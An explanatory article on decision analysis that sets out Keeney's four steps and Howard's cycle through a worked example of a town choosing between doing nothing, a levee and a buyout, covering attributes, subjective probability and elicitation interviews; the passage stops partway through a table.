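# Decision analysis in four steps: objectives, uncertainty, utility and ranking by expected utility

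## The four steps and who set them out

Decision analysis is a procedure for choosing among options when aims conflict and results are uncertain. Ronald Howard at Stanford University, Howard Raiffa at Harvard University and Raiffa's doctoral student Ralph Keeney developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Early users applied it to the siting of airports and power plants, medical treatment and personal investment. An analyst works with the decision maker, expresses the decision maker's beliefs as probabilities and preferences as numbers on a scale, and then calculates which option scores best on average.

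In *Decision Analysis*, an overview for readers outside the field, Keeney (1982) described the method as "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex for common sense alone. He wrote that such problems share five features: someone wants to achieve certain objectives; they must choose one of several alternatives; the alternatives lead to different consequences; the consequences are usually uncertain; and some consequences are worth more than others. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) had already explained that a formal method is needed because people find it very difficult to weigh all of this logically and consistently in their heads.

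An imaginary town has 400 homes exposed to a river. The town council can do nothing at no cost, build a levee for 20 million dollars, or buy the homes and move the residents out for 40 million. The river floods with probability 0.5 over the council's planning period, and when it does, the levee, if built, holds with probability 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that either all 400 homes flood or none does.

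### Keeney's four steps

Keeney wrote his 1975 paper as a research memorandum at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a centre near Vienna that the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had set up during the Cold War. He referred readers to Raiffa for the philosophy of decision analysis and divided the work into four steps:

1. structure the problem;
2. quantify the uncertainties;
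3. quantify the decision maker's preferences;
4. evaluate the alternatives.

Structuring starts with the *decision maker*, the person or body whose beliefs and preferences the analysis represents, which here is the council. The council's *objectives*, the things it wants to achieve or avoid, are to spend little and to keep homes dry. Each objective needs an *attribute*, a scale that measures how far the council achieves it. The attributes here are cost in millions of dollars, from 0 to 40, and the number of homes flooded, from 0 to 400. The council also lists its *alternatives*, the courses of action it is comparing. A *consequence* is a full outcome, with one level on every attribute, so (20, 400) means that the town spends $20 million on a levee and 400 homes flood anyway. The three alternatives can produce five different consequences.

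In the second step, the analyst assigns each alternative a probability distribution over its consequences. If the town does nothing, the homes flood whenever the river does, which has probability 0.5. With a levee, they flood only if the river floods and the levee fails, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. After a buyout, no exposed homes remain, so the probability is 0. Analysts call any set of possible consequences with a probability for each a *lottery*. The levee is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of (20, 0) and a 0.1 chance of (20, 400).

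Keeney allowed probabilities to come from any suitable mix of mathematical models, simulations, data and personal judgement. Judgement raises the problem of *calibration*, which Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) defined in *Decision Analysis in Management Science* as the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An engineer who gives each of a hundred levees a 0.8 chance of holding is well calibrated if about eighty hold.

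The third step produces a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to consequences. Keeney required that a preferred consequence have a higher number and that, under uncertainty, the alternative with the higher expected utility be the preferred one. An ordinary ranking meets only the first requirement. To meet the second, analysts ask questions about lotteries, usually the *standard gamble*, in which the respondent gives the probability that makes a lottery between the best and worst outcomes exactly as good as a given sure outcome.

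For cost, the best outcome is paying nothing and the worst is paying 40 million, so their utilities are 1 and 0. The analyst offers the council a choice between paying 20 million for certain and a lottery with probability p of paying nothing and 1 − p of paying 40 million. If the council is indifferent at p = 0.6, its cost utility for 20 million is 0.6. An even-odds lottery would also cost 20 million on average, so a council that requires p = 0.6 is averse to risk on cost. The flood utilities can be assigned without a lottery, because the homes either all stay dry (1) or all flood (0).

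Two single scales still have to become one. The *scaling constant* of an attribute is the utility of having that attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst; experimenters often call it a weight. Spending nothing while all 400 homes flood has utility 0.3, the scaling constant for cost. Keeping every home dry at a cost of 40 million has utility 0.6, the scaling constant for flooding. (That 0.6 is a separate judgement from the cost utility of 20 million, and the two agree only by coincidence.) The overall utility is

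utility = 0.3 × cost utility + 0.6 × flood utility + 0.1 × cost utility × flood utility.

The last term, whose origin lies in the theory of step three, brings the utility of the best consequence up to 1.

A formula this simple is valid only if the council's preferences meet certain independence conditions. *Utility independence* means that preferences among lotteries on one attribute do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. The council must give the same answer of 0.6 to the cost question whether it imagines the homes dry or flooded. *Preferential independence*, which matters only when there are three or more attributes, means that trade-offs between two attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. If the town also counted acres of wetland lost, the amount it would pay to save one more home would have to be the same at 10 acres lost as at 500.

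In the fourth step, the analyst calculates the *expected utility* of each alternative, which is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. For the levee, the utility is 0.18 + 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.84 if the homes stay dry and 0.18 if they flood. Its expected utility is therefore 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.774.

| Alternative | Cost (million dollars) | Chance that the homes flood | Utility if dry | Utility if flooded | Expected utility |
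|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Levee | 20 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.774 |
| Buyout | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | does not arise | 0.60 |

The levee ranks first, then doing nothing, then the buyout. The size of the utilities has no meaning on its own, because doubling every utility or adding ten to each would leave the ranking unchanged. To gauge how much the council likes the levee, an analyst can find its *certainty equivalent*, the sure outcome the council judges exactly as good as the lottery. If cost utility falls in a straight line between 20 and 40 million dollars, a plan that costs 25.5 million and is certain to keep every home dry also has utility 0.774. The council would therefore pay up to about 5.5 million dollars more than the levee's price to remove the remaining one-in-ten risk.

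The fourth step also includes *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs to see whether the ranking changes. If the probability of a flood is below about 0.28 and the other inputs stay the same, doing nothing ranks above the levee. The buyout ranks below the levee at every flood probability. If hydrologists disagree about whether the probability is 0.4 or 0.6, the council can therefore choose the levee without settling the question. It would need to settle a disagreement between 0.2 and 0.5, because doing nothing ranks first at 0.2.

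Keeney considered the third step, assessing utility, the weakest in practice. He observed that most modellers already defined their problems and ran simulations that produced probabilities, but then gave the output to a decision maker who informally combined it with preferences nobody had written down. The decision maker was therefore assessing utility and ranking the options at the same time, mentally. The theory that could separate these two steps was still new in 1975.

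### From gambles to a named field

Smith and von Winterfeldt traced the idea of averaging utilities rather than dollars to Daniel Bernoulli. In 1738 he wanted to explain why people buy insurance even though it loses them money on average, and he proposed that they maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern laid the modern foundation in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms ranks gambles by expected utility. They took the probabilities as given, but in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) the statistician Leonard Savage derived personal probabilities and utilities together from preferences among gambles.

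Savage's aim was a theory of statistics. Robert Schlaifer, a colleague of Raiffa's at Harvard Business School, did much to move the field towards practical decisions. According to Raiffa's personal history of the field, *Decision Analysis* (2002), Schlaifer had trained as a scholar of classical Greek and was teaching statistics only because the school's one statistician had retired. He read the classic works on statistics, decided they were wrong, and began to teach his own version, in which business managers supplied the probabilities. Raiffa had come from Columbia University as a "closet subjectivist" who believed that judgement belonged in probability but whose colleagues there violently disagreed. He became Schlaifer's mathematics tutor. Schlaifer published *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* in 1959, and he and Raiffa published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in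 1961.

Both soon found the statistical framework too narrow. It suited choices that depended on one unknown quantity, which the decision maker could estimate from a sample. Typical business problems had several uncertainties, and for some of them the only evidence was the opinion of a production manager or a marketing specialist. Raiffa taught with decision trees, diagrams that set out choices and chance events in order, and became known as "Mr. Decision Tree". From 1964 he gave a graduate course in Harvard's economics department under the name decision analysis.

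Howard arrived at the same name independently, as Raiffa learned only much later. Matheson (2026), in *Engineering Good Decisions*, a memoir co-written with Ali Abbas, Eric Horvitz and Carl Spetzler, recalled that Howard was running a seminar for General Electric executives when one of them asked whether the material could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard replied, "Of course," and spent the night wondering how. He later coined the term for whatever would bridge that gap between theory and practice. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, dated the coinage to 1963. The term first appeared in print in Howard's 1966 conference paper, "Decision Analysis: Applied Decision Theory", though Raiffa was using it in the classroom before then.

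### Howard's cycle

In "The Foundations of Decision Analysis" (1968), which Howard and Matheson reprinted, Howard set out a repeating cycle of three phases: deterministic, probabilistic and informational. Some sources nevertheless credit him with the four steps.

In the *deterministic phase* the analyst builds a model that connects the variables the decision maker controls, and those outside the decision maker's control, to a single measure of value. The model does not include probabilities yet. The analyst sets every variable to a typical figure, then moves one at a time across its plausible range, roughly from its 10th to its 90th percentile, and records how the value changes. The analyst leaves variables that hardly affect the value out of the uncertainty modelling. Howard estimated that this phase takes about 60 per cent of the total effort.

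The *probabilistic phase* takes about 25 per cent. The analyst assigns probability distributions to the remaining variables, so that each possible decision yields a lottery over value. If one lottery has a better chance than the others of exceeding any given value, it is the best choice whatever the decision maker's attitude to risk. Otherwise the analyst constructs a utility curve for the decision maker and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

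The remaining 15 per cent goes to the *informational phase*, which Keeney's list does not have as a separate step. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who can reveal the true value of any uncertain variable, and asked what fee would leave the decision maker no better and no worse off than without the service. No real survey, experiment or pilot plant can be worth more than that fee. In the town's case, if the clairvoyant says the river will not flood, the council does nothing and gets utility 1. If the clairvoyant says it will flood, the council builds the levee, which then has an expected utility of 0.708. Each answer has probability 0.5, so free clairvoyance would raise expected utility from 0.774 to 0.854. If cost utility is again linear between the known points, the council should pay at most about 8 million dollars for this information. A hydrological study priced at 10 million would therefore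 not be worth buying, however accurate it was.

After the third phase, the decision maker either acts or gathers more information. If they gather more, they add it to the model and repeat the cycle. Howard presented this cycle as a convenient way to think about an analysis, not as the only method. He also wanted the model built in three versions, first a crude pilot, then a detailed prototype and finally a production version.

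Much of Howard's procedure overlaps with Keeney's steps, but the two men handled preferences differently. Howard wanted one value for each outcome, normally in money, even where the outcome involved loss of life or limb. He granted that assigning these values might be very difficult but saw no rational alternative. His utility curve then described attitude to risk over that single amount. Under his method the council would first have to put a price on a flooded home, whereas Keeney's lets it keep dollars and homes on separate scales and use the answers to the lottery questions to set the trade-off between them.

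### Several objectives at once

Raiffa's book *Decision Analysis* also came out in 1968. It covered decision trees, personal probabilities, utility and group decisions, but Raiffa later regretted how little it offered on finding objectives and alternatives. He had already begun working on conflicting objectives separately. He spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government, reading its reports critically. He thought the analysts too often neglected competing objectives and let the things they could easily measure crowd out the rest. In response he wrote a report on decisions with multiple objectives, which introduced preferential and utility independence. Versions of it circulated from 1967.

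When Harvard made Raiffa an offer in 1957, he and his wife scored Harvard and Columbia on ten objectives, and Harvard won easily.

Keeney took the RAND ideas much further, first in his doctoral work and then with Raiffa in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Raiffa described the book as the first serious attempt at analytical techniques for the value side of decisions, and gave Keeney most of the credit for developing the theory. The 1975 memorandum with the four steps came out just before the book, at the institute where Raiffa had been the first director until that year. Keeney's 1982 overview presented the approach to people who were not decision analysts.

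### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive aims

The founders defined decision analysis in slightly different words. The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* gives Howard's definition, a body of knowledge and practice for "the logical illumination of decision problems", and Raiffa's from 1968, in which decision analysis prescribes how a person should choose consistently with their own basic judgements and preferences. Raiffa's verb, *prescribe*, matters because research on decisions has three different aims, and evidence that bears on one may not bear on another.

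Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguished descriptive work, on how people do decide, from normative work, on how rational people would decide, and prescriptive work, on how to help ordinary people who would like to be more rational. Normative models start from axioms that people accept, on reflection, as logical guidance. The main examples are the theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. Descriptive models try to predict real choices, and they fail if people choose differently. The best known is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to capture how people depart from expected utility. Decision analysis is mainly prescriptive. It takes its standard from normative theory and has to allow for how people actually decide.

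In the flood example, the normative claim is that a council which accepts the axioms should build the levee, given its probabilities and utilities. A descriptive study might find that the same council answers the cost question with 0.6 on Monday and 0.75 on Thursday, or that it would never have chosen by expected utility on its own. Neither finding refutes the axioms, but the first may undermine the advice, because all the numbers in the calculation come from people whose answers are unstable.

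Smith and von Winterfeldt proposed testing prescriptive models pragmatically, by whether decision makers find them helpful and whether people who use them decide better. The second is much harder to establish. Some practitioners emphasize a group's ability to move forward. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, an essay by an academic and consultant with more than fifty years of experience, treats the theorems as building blocks for a model that is good enough for the people responsible to agree on what to do next, though a council could agree on a flood plan and still choose the wrong one.

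## The theory of step one: objectives, attributes and alternatives

The later steps can work only with the objectives, attributes and alternatives that the analyst and the decision maker write down in step one. Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, argued that people actually make the decision at this point, because the choice of goals and attributes "fairly well determines" the conclusions in advance, though he admitted that this was somewhat overstated. Theorists have still studied step one less than the others. Franco and Montibeller (2011) noted an extensive literature on the axioms but few studies of how to structure a model.

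### Breaking down a general concern

A decision maker usually begins with a concern too broad to measure, such as looking after the staff or protecting the environment. The analyst and the decision maker divide it into more specific objectives, and divide those again, until each objective at the bottom of the resulting hierarchy is narrow enough to measure with an attribute. *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (Raiffa, 1969), the RAND report that introduced the independence conditions, describes a procedure for building the hierarchy and gives examples from transport and medical treatment.

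Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an American engineering and environmental firm, drew up such a hierarchy in 1972. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) sets it out in full. The top level was the firm's stated purpose, an environment in which employees could realise their personal, professional and financial goals. One branch, financial growth, divided into shareholders' investment, the retirement plan and pay. The other, growth in professional capabilities, included geographic reach, range of services and staff training. The bottom level had twelve attributes, such as retained earnings as a percentage of fees.

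DEX's *Tree of Attributes*, a guide to building decision models, recommends both splitting complex attributes from the top down and grouping similar ones from the bottom up. A group with an obvious name is probably sensible. Analysts could subdivide an objective indefinitely, so they also need a way to decide when to stop. Keeney and Raiffa suggested asking whether leaving an objective out could change which alternative is best.

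### Ends and means

Some objectives matter only because they lead to something else. Analysts find these by asking why each objective matters. A health department may want less sulphur dioxide in the air so that fewer people fall ill. If the analyst asks why that matters, the department will probably answer that it matters in itself. In this decision, reducing illness is a *fundamental objective* and cleaner air is a *means objective*.

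Only fundamental objectives belong in the hierarchy. Dividing health into illness and death specifies what the department means by health, whereas cleaner air is a means to it. If the analyst scored both cleaner air and illness, they would credit a filter twice for preventing illness, and would credit a filter in an uninhabited valley even though it protected nobody.

In 1972, Woodward-Clyde's planning committee measured the firm's reach outside the United States by the share of promising foreign centres that the firm covered. The 1974 committee replaced this attribute with overseas fees as a percentage of American fees. It reasoned that the main purposes of expanding abroad were to soften the effect of an American recession and to take advantage of current foreign opportunities. The new figure is easier to obtain and shows more directly how vulnerable the firm is to a recession at home.

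Baecher gave practical reasons for measuring basic objectives, his term for those that concern fundamental human values. People have stronger feelings about these objectives, can state their preferences about them more easily, and change those preferences less as they learn about an issue. Governments changed the radiation doses they permitted as scientists learned more about radiation, but he doubted that people's feelings about illness and death had changed nearly as much.

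### Five tests for a set of attributes

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Keeney and Raiffa asked that a set of attributes be complete, operational, decomposable, nonredundant and minimal.

A *complete* set of attributes covers every important objective. If the set is incomplete, an alternative can rank first because nobody measured its worst feature. Baecher's study of nuclear sites risked leaving out politics. A colleague who had spent thirteen years in Washington told him that officials worry above all about provoking a group with political influence. The team therefore proposed two more attributes, the delay that opposition would cause and the probability of having to redesign the plant.

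Attributes are *operational* if analysts can estimate them and the decision maker can understand them well enough to state preferences. For damage to an ecosystem, Baecher considered Shannon's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each species' share of all the individuals counted. The index is high when many species are equally common and zero when only one remains. It may track total damage better than a count of one species, but an official has no obvious way to decide how many dollars to spend to prevent a fall from 2.1 to 1.8. Baecher recognized this difficulty but still proposed trying the index, with the population of a single species as a fallback.

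A *decomposable* set lets the decision maker judge a few attributes at a time. Woodward-Clyde's set lost this property when the firm tried to divide base pay into three attributes: pay for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates to become associates. The committee cared about fairness between these groups, so how much of the firm's retained earnings it would give up to raise the candidates' pay depended on how large a rise the other two groups were getting. This dependence violates preferential independence. The firm went back to a single figure for base pay and relied on committee members to consider fairness when they judged it.

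In a *nonredundant* set of attributes, no loss counts twice. Suppose the analyst in the flood example adds insurance payouts as a third attribute. Insurers pay out exactly when the homes flood, so this attribute counts the same loss again. If a simple weighted sum replaces the council's formula, with one-third of the weight on cost and two-thirds on flooded homes, doing nothing and the buyout tie at 0.67. If payouts then get the same weight as flooded homes, and the analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1, the buyout scores 0.80 and doing nothing 0.60, although the council cares no more about flooding than before. Similarly, Woodward-Clyde removed "ability to attract shareholders' investment" from its list because retained earnings and the pay attributes already covered it.

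A *minimal* set is as small as the other tests allow. Every extra attribute gives the decision maker another utility function and another scaling constant to assess. Woodward-Clyde merged its two retirement-plan attributes because both served the same fundamental objective, and so ended with ten attributes instead of twelve.

Completeness and minimality conflict. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) observed in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* that studies often become more superficial as they become more extensive. They added that a problem generally has no unique set of attributes, and that the choice depends on how the analyst intends to use them.

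### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

A *natural attribute* follows directly from the objective, as dollars do from cost. The analyst may still have to choose between several. Deaths and life expectancy both look like natural measures of a health hazard, but they can rank two hazards differently if one kills mostly children and the other mostly old people.

Harm to salmon was harder to measure when Woodward-Clyde compared sites for a nuclear plant. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, explained that the number of fish killed was not enough, because losing 1,000 salmon destroys the whole population of a stream that holds 1,000 but barely affects one that holds 50,000. The percentage killed also mattered, partly because salmon from different streams differ slightly in ancestry, but a percentage alone ignores how many fish there are. For streams with fewer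 than 100,000 salmon, the analysts built a utility function over both the size of the population and the percentage killed. In larger streams a plant could hardly kill as much as half the fish, so they used only the number killed.

A *constructed attribute* is a scale that the analyst creates for a particular problem, usually with a description in words for each level. In 1974, Kalelkar and colleagues at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little used one for environmental damage when comparing the safety of moving hazardous chemicals by rail, road, water and pipeline. Its levels range from no effect to an environment so sterile that no species can return. Levels in between include the loss of leaves that grow back the following year and the death of most smaller animals. Such a scale puts odours and harm to plants and animals on one list. The increase in harm from one level to the next may not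 be constant, so the decision maker still has to assign utilities to the levels.

A *proxy attribute* is correlated with the objective but does not measure it directly. Analysts often use a pollutant's concentration as a proxy for illness because the concentration is easier to measure.

Gros (1975), in *Power Plant Siting*, relied on proxies in a study of where a regional agency should put 1,000-megawatt nuclear units on the New England coast. He wanted to represent the preferences of four groups: environmentalists, utility companies, regulators and local people. People who knew each group's interests answered the utility questions on its behalf. Keeney listed the four attributes:

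- monetary cost;
- the population within fifteen miles of the site;
- the temperature of the water released after cooling;
- the capacity of the site, in 1,000-megawatt units.

Gros then looked for plans that were *Pareto-admissible*, which means that no other plan would suit one group better without suiting another worse.

The population figure presumably stands for the harm that an accident could do, and the water temperature for harm to marine life. Both are easy to obtain, but the population figure counts a person fourteen miles away the same as one next to the fence, and it doesn't depend on how reliable the reactor is. Using it also makes the utility questions harder. To say how much money is worth spending to have 10,000 fewer people nearby, a respondent has to guess how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, then decide what preventing those deaths is worth. Two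 groups may therefore give different answers because they value safety differently or because they disagree about reactor risks, which is awkward in a study designed to show where their preferences conflict.

*Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) reported that Keeney and Raiffa had this kind of difficulty in mind when they argued that utility functions over proxies require complex judgements. For radiation, Baecher proposed asking about illness and death, and using a probability model to connect them to the dose. This keeps the facts in step two and the values in step three. He accepted that this might not always be possible, and that some decision makers might have a real feeling for what a dose means.

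Keeney and Gregory, in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, later complained that analysts usually give too little thought to choosing attributes. They wanted each attribute to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The attribute "population within fifteen miles" is unambiguous and easy to understand, but it is not direct.

### Where the alternatives come from

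In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney argued that decision makers should state their objectives first and use them to think of alternatives, because alternatives matter only as ways of achieving what people value. Most decisions begin with the alternatives instead. A utility company that has three sites on offer, for example, looks for criteria to choose among them.

One way to find alternatives is to take each objective alone and ask what would achieve it if nothing else mattered, then repeat the question for two objectives together, and so on. In the flood example, caring only about dry homes suggests the buyout and caring only about cost suggests doing nothing. Considering both might suggest raising the lowest houses on stilts, which was not on the council's list. Means objectives have no place in the ranking, but they are useful here because each one suggests something the decision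 maker could do.

Analysis can also start from the existing alternatives and improve them. Bell and colleagues pointed out that an analyst can often find what is wrong with a proposal and design another without that fault. But they acknowledged evidence that formal analysis often impedes imagination, as well as evidence that it can stimulate it.

Raiffa blamed the neglect of objectives and alternatives in his 1968 book on his enthusiasm for the mathematics. "I completely missed the boat," he admitted in 2002. He wrote *Smart Choices* (1999) for the general public with John Hammond and Keeney, partly to correct this, and described it as what the earlier book should have included. He and Keeney still disagreed about value-focused thinking, which Raiffa considered a neglected part of decision analysis and Keeney considered a separate specialty.

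### What step one assumes

The later steps assume that the decision maker can settle the objectives before seeing the ranking, that the list of alternatives includes a good one, and that the attributes leave out nothing that matters. If either of the last two assumptions is false, the later steps will not reveal it. Ranking by expected utility identifies the best of the listed alternatives, even if they are all poor. Sensitivity analysis changes only the numbers already in the model, so it cannot reveal a missing attribute. Experiments have found that people asked to list their objectives leave out many that they themselves consider important.

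Critics have also attacked the assumption that the objectives come first. They argue that people often have no settled objectives for the analyst to write down, and instead work them out while answering the analyst's questions. Bell and colleagues conceded that merely bringing in an analyst may bias the outcome.

Decision analysts reply that they repeat the steps and expect the objectives to change as they do. Researchers at the Vienna institute who studied the spruce budworm, a pest that destroys forests in New Brunswick, Canada, needed several rounds to arrive at their three main objectives: recreation, employment and the profits of lumber companies. Woodward-Clyde also revised its target for staff training. It scored a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, and in 1972 set the ideal average at 2.25. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the group's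 firms, calculated that if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, half would need doctorates to reach that average, and Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1.

Nair constructed that preference during the analysis, and it was a better preference as a result, because he now knew what the number meant. The reply works less well when a decision maker dislikes the ranking and adjusts the objectives until a favourite comes out on top. The two kinds of revision can look the same to an observer. Woodward-Clyde was less tempted than most to adjust its objectives this way, because it was using the exercise to help its executives discuss the firm's aims and had no particular decision to evaluate.

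## The theory of step two: a probability distribution for each alternative

Once the council has fixed its alternatives and attributes, it has to judge how likely each consequence would be under each alternative. Keeney wrote this judgement as p_j(x), the probability of consequence x if the decision maker chooses alternative j. For each alternative the probabilities add up to 1. If u(x) is the utility of x, the expected utility of alternative j is

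Σ p_j(x) u(x),

summed over all the consequences. The utility function is the same for every alternative, so any difference between the levee and the buyout has to show up in p_j.

### From one river to three distributions

The simplest way to work out these probabilities is a *decision tree*. It begins with a branch for each alternative and splits again at each uncertain event. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that lead to the same consequence. On the levee branch, one path to (20, 0) is a river that stays within its banks, with probability 0.5. The other is a flood that the levee holds back, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The levee therefore gives (20, 0) a probability of 0.9. The same river produces three different distributions:

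| Consequence (cost in millions, homes flooded) | Do nothing | Levee | Buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 400) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (20, 400) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (40, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A real river could reach any height and flood any number of homes, which would give the tree too many branches to draw. The analyst can write a simulation instead. Each run draws the rainfall at random, calculates how high the river rises and counts the flooded homes, once with the levee and once without it. After thousands of runs, the share that end in a given consequence under each alternative estimates the probability of that consequence.

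That share is not quite p_j(x), because it leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) explain in *The use of multiple models within an organisation* that some uncertainty comes from the inputs and some from the model, which only approximates reality. Suppose an engineering model gives the levee a 0.9 chance of holding. The engineer thinks there is a 0.75 chance that the model is sound, and that if it isn't, the levee has a 0.5 chance of holding. The tree should then use a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

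Ten yes-or-no events make 1,024 paths, so large problems need shortcuts. One is the *influence diagram*, which has a node for each event, decision or value and an arrow wherever one may bear directly on another. Missing arrows mark independence, which people find easier to judge than probabilities. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, used this to build Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes from more than 100 findings. By recording finer judgements of independence, he cut the number of probabilities his expert had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. An earlier version had assumed that all the findings were independent once the disease was known. Heckerman found that dropping this assumption improved the diagnoses enough to justify the extra work.

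### Degrees of belief

Flood records can help the council choose a figure for the river, but this planning period will happen only once, so nobody can observe 0.5 as a frequency. Decision analysts treat the figure as a *subjective probability*, which measures how strongly a particular person believes the event will happen. Two hydrologists with different information can give different probabilities without either making a mistake.

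Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) uses betting to explain why a person's probabilities should follow the rules of probability. It treats a person's probability for an event as the price, per dollar of prize, at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. If the prices break the rules, an opponent can combine bets so that the person is certain to lose money overall. Prices that avoid this are *coherent*. For example, if the council values a $100 bet on a flood at $50 and a $100 bet against a flood at $60, it will pay $110 for the pair and collect $100 whether or not there is a flood.

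The same argument justifies the multiplication in the tree. Suppose the council gives a flood probability 0.5 and gives the levee a 0.2 chance of failing in one, yet puts the chance of a flood *and* a failed levee at 0.15 instead of 0.1. An opponent can make three trades with it:

- sell the council, for $15, a ticket that pays $100 if the river floods and the levee fails;
- buy from it, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if the levee fails in a flood, with the $20 returned if there is no flood;
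- buy from it, for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if the river floods.

With no flood, the opponent gains $15 and loses $10. With a flood that the levee holds back, the opponent receives $15 and $20 and pays out $20 and $10. If the levee fails, the two $100 payments cancel and the rest is the same. The council loses $5 in every case.

Coherence is a weak requirement. A council that assigns a probability of 0.001 to a flood is coherent as long as it assigns 0.999 to there being no flood, even if the river has flooded every ten years. De Finetti's argument also assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount, which is roughly true only for small stakes.

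Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had already found a way round that second problem in an essay published in 1931, after his death. Smith and von Winterfeldt credit him with showing that preferences among gambles reveal probabilities and utilities together. One of his examples is a traveller at a fork in the road who could walk some distance to ask the way. If p is the traveller's confidence in the road they would otherwise take, and r and w are the values of taking the right and wrong roads, asking is worth at most (1 − p)(r − w). The longest walk the traveller would accept therefore measures p. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of probability and described it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. An analyst who takes this view only has to find out what a hydrologist would choose,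 without having to detect a feeling of confidence in the hydrologist's mind.

### The elicitation interview

Statisticians who agreed with Raiffa and Schlaifer in principle still warned them that real experts would refuse to supply such numbers. They and their students asked experts anyway, mostly design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated, but Raiffa and Schlaifer worried about the quality of the answers. They learned to ask each question in two ways and point out any inconsistency so the expert could reconsider. Savage defended using such imperfect answers: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

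In 1972, Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute set out a full interview protocol in "Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis", which Howard and Matheson reprinted. Smith and von Winterfeldt wrote in 2004 that the protocol and its variations were still widely used. An analyst using it to get a hydrologist's distribution for the river's highest level would go through five phases.

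In the first stage, *motivating*, the analyst explains the purpose and looks for reasons why the expert might distort the answers. A sales manager may forecast low to beat the forecast. Specialists may hide their doubts because people expect them to know.

In the *structuring* phase, the two refine the definition of the quantity until it passes the *clarity test*, meaning that a clairvoyant could give its value as a single number without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1974" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know how much wheat, what kind, the date, the exchange and whether to quote the buying or selling price. The closing price of durum wheat on a named day at the Chicago exchange passes. "Will the river flood?" also fails, but "the highest reading in metres at the bridge gauge before the end of 2060" passes.

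*Conditioning* means finding out how the expert arrives at an answer. A hydrologist may start from last year's peak and adjust too little, or give too much weight to a recent storm. Experts also make unstated assumptions, for example that an upstream dam will stay in place. The analyst can add whether the dam stays in place to the tree as a separate event and ask someone else about it.

The *encoding* phase produces the numbers. The analyst first asks the hydrologist for the highest and lowest plausible river levels, then for scenarios in which the river goes beyond them. Imagining extreme outcomes makes people give them more probability, which helps because stated ranges are usually too narrow. The analyst then uses a *probability wheel*, a disc with a red sector, a blue sector and a pointer, and asks whether the hydrologist would rather bet that the river will stay below five metres or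 that the wheel will stop with the pointer on red. The analyst changes the size of the red sector until the hydrologist has no preference. If the red sector then covers 70 per cent of the disc, the hydrologist's probability that the river will stay below five metres is 0.7.

Spetzler and Staël von Holstein advised against starting with a likely value, because later answers would stay too close to it. They numbered each answer and plotted it on a graph to show inconsistencies and gaps. The wheel works only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, since people cannot compare very thin sectors. For rarer events, the analyst can use a different comparison, such as the chance of tossing ten heads in a row, about 1 in 1,000.

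In the last phase, *verifying*, the analyst fits a curve to the answers and offers pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is right. The interview ends once the expert has been indifferent between the two bets in three to five pairs. The preparation may take longer than the questions about numbers. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein thought it dangerous to let people do this without an analyst, even people trained in statistics.

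Verifying compares the curve with the hydrologist's beliefs. Testing whether those beliefs are accurate requires a record of many forecasts and outcomes, which nobody will have for a river's next thirty years. In a 1976 paper that Howard and Matheson also reprinted, the petroleum specialist E. C. Capen suggested a rough correction for hard cases. The estimator writes down a range, assumes that it has only a 40 per cent chance of containing the true value, and widens it accordingly. An estimate of 3 to 6 million barrels of oil then becomes a 90 per cent range of about 1.4 to 12 million.

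### What "if alternative j is chosen" means

Savage set up decisions differently from Keeney. He began with *states of the world*, which the decision maker's act does not influence, and gave each state one probability. An act is then a rule that assigns a consequence to every state. The flood problem has three:

| State | Probability | Do nothing | Levee | Buyout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river does not flood | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (20, 0) | (40, 0) |
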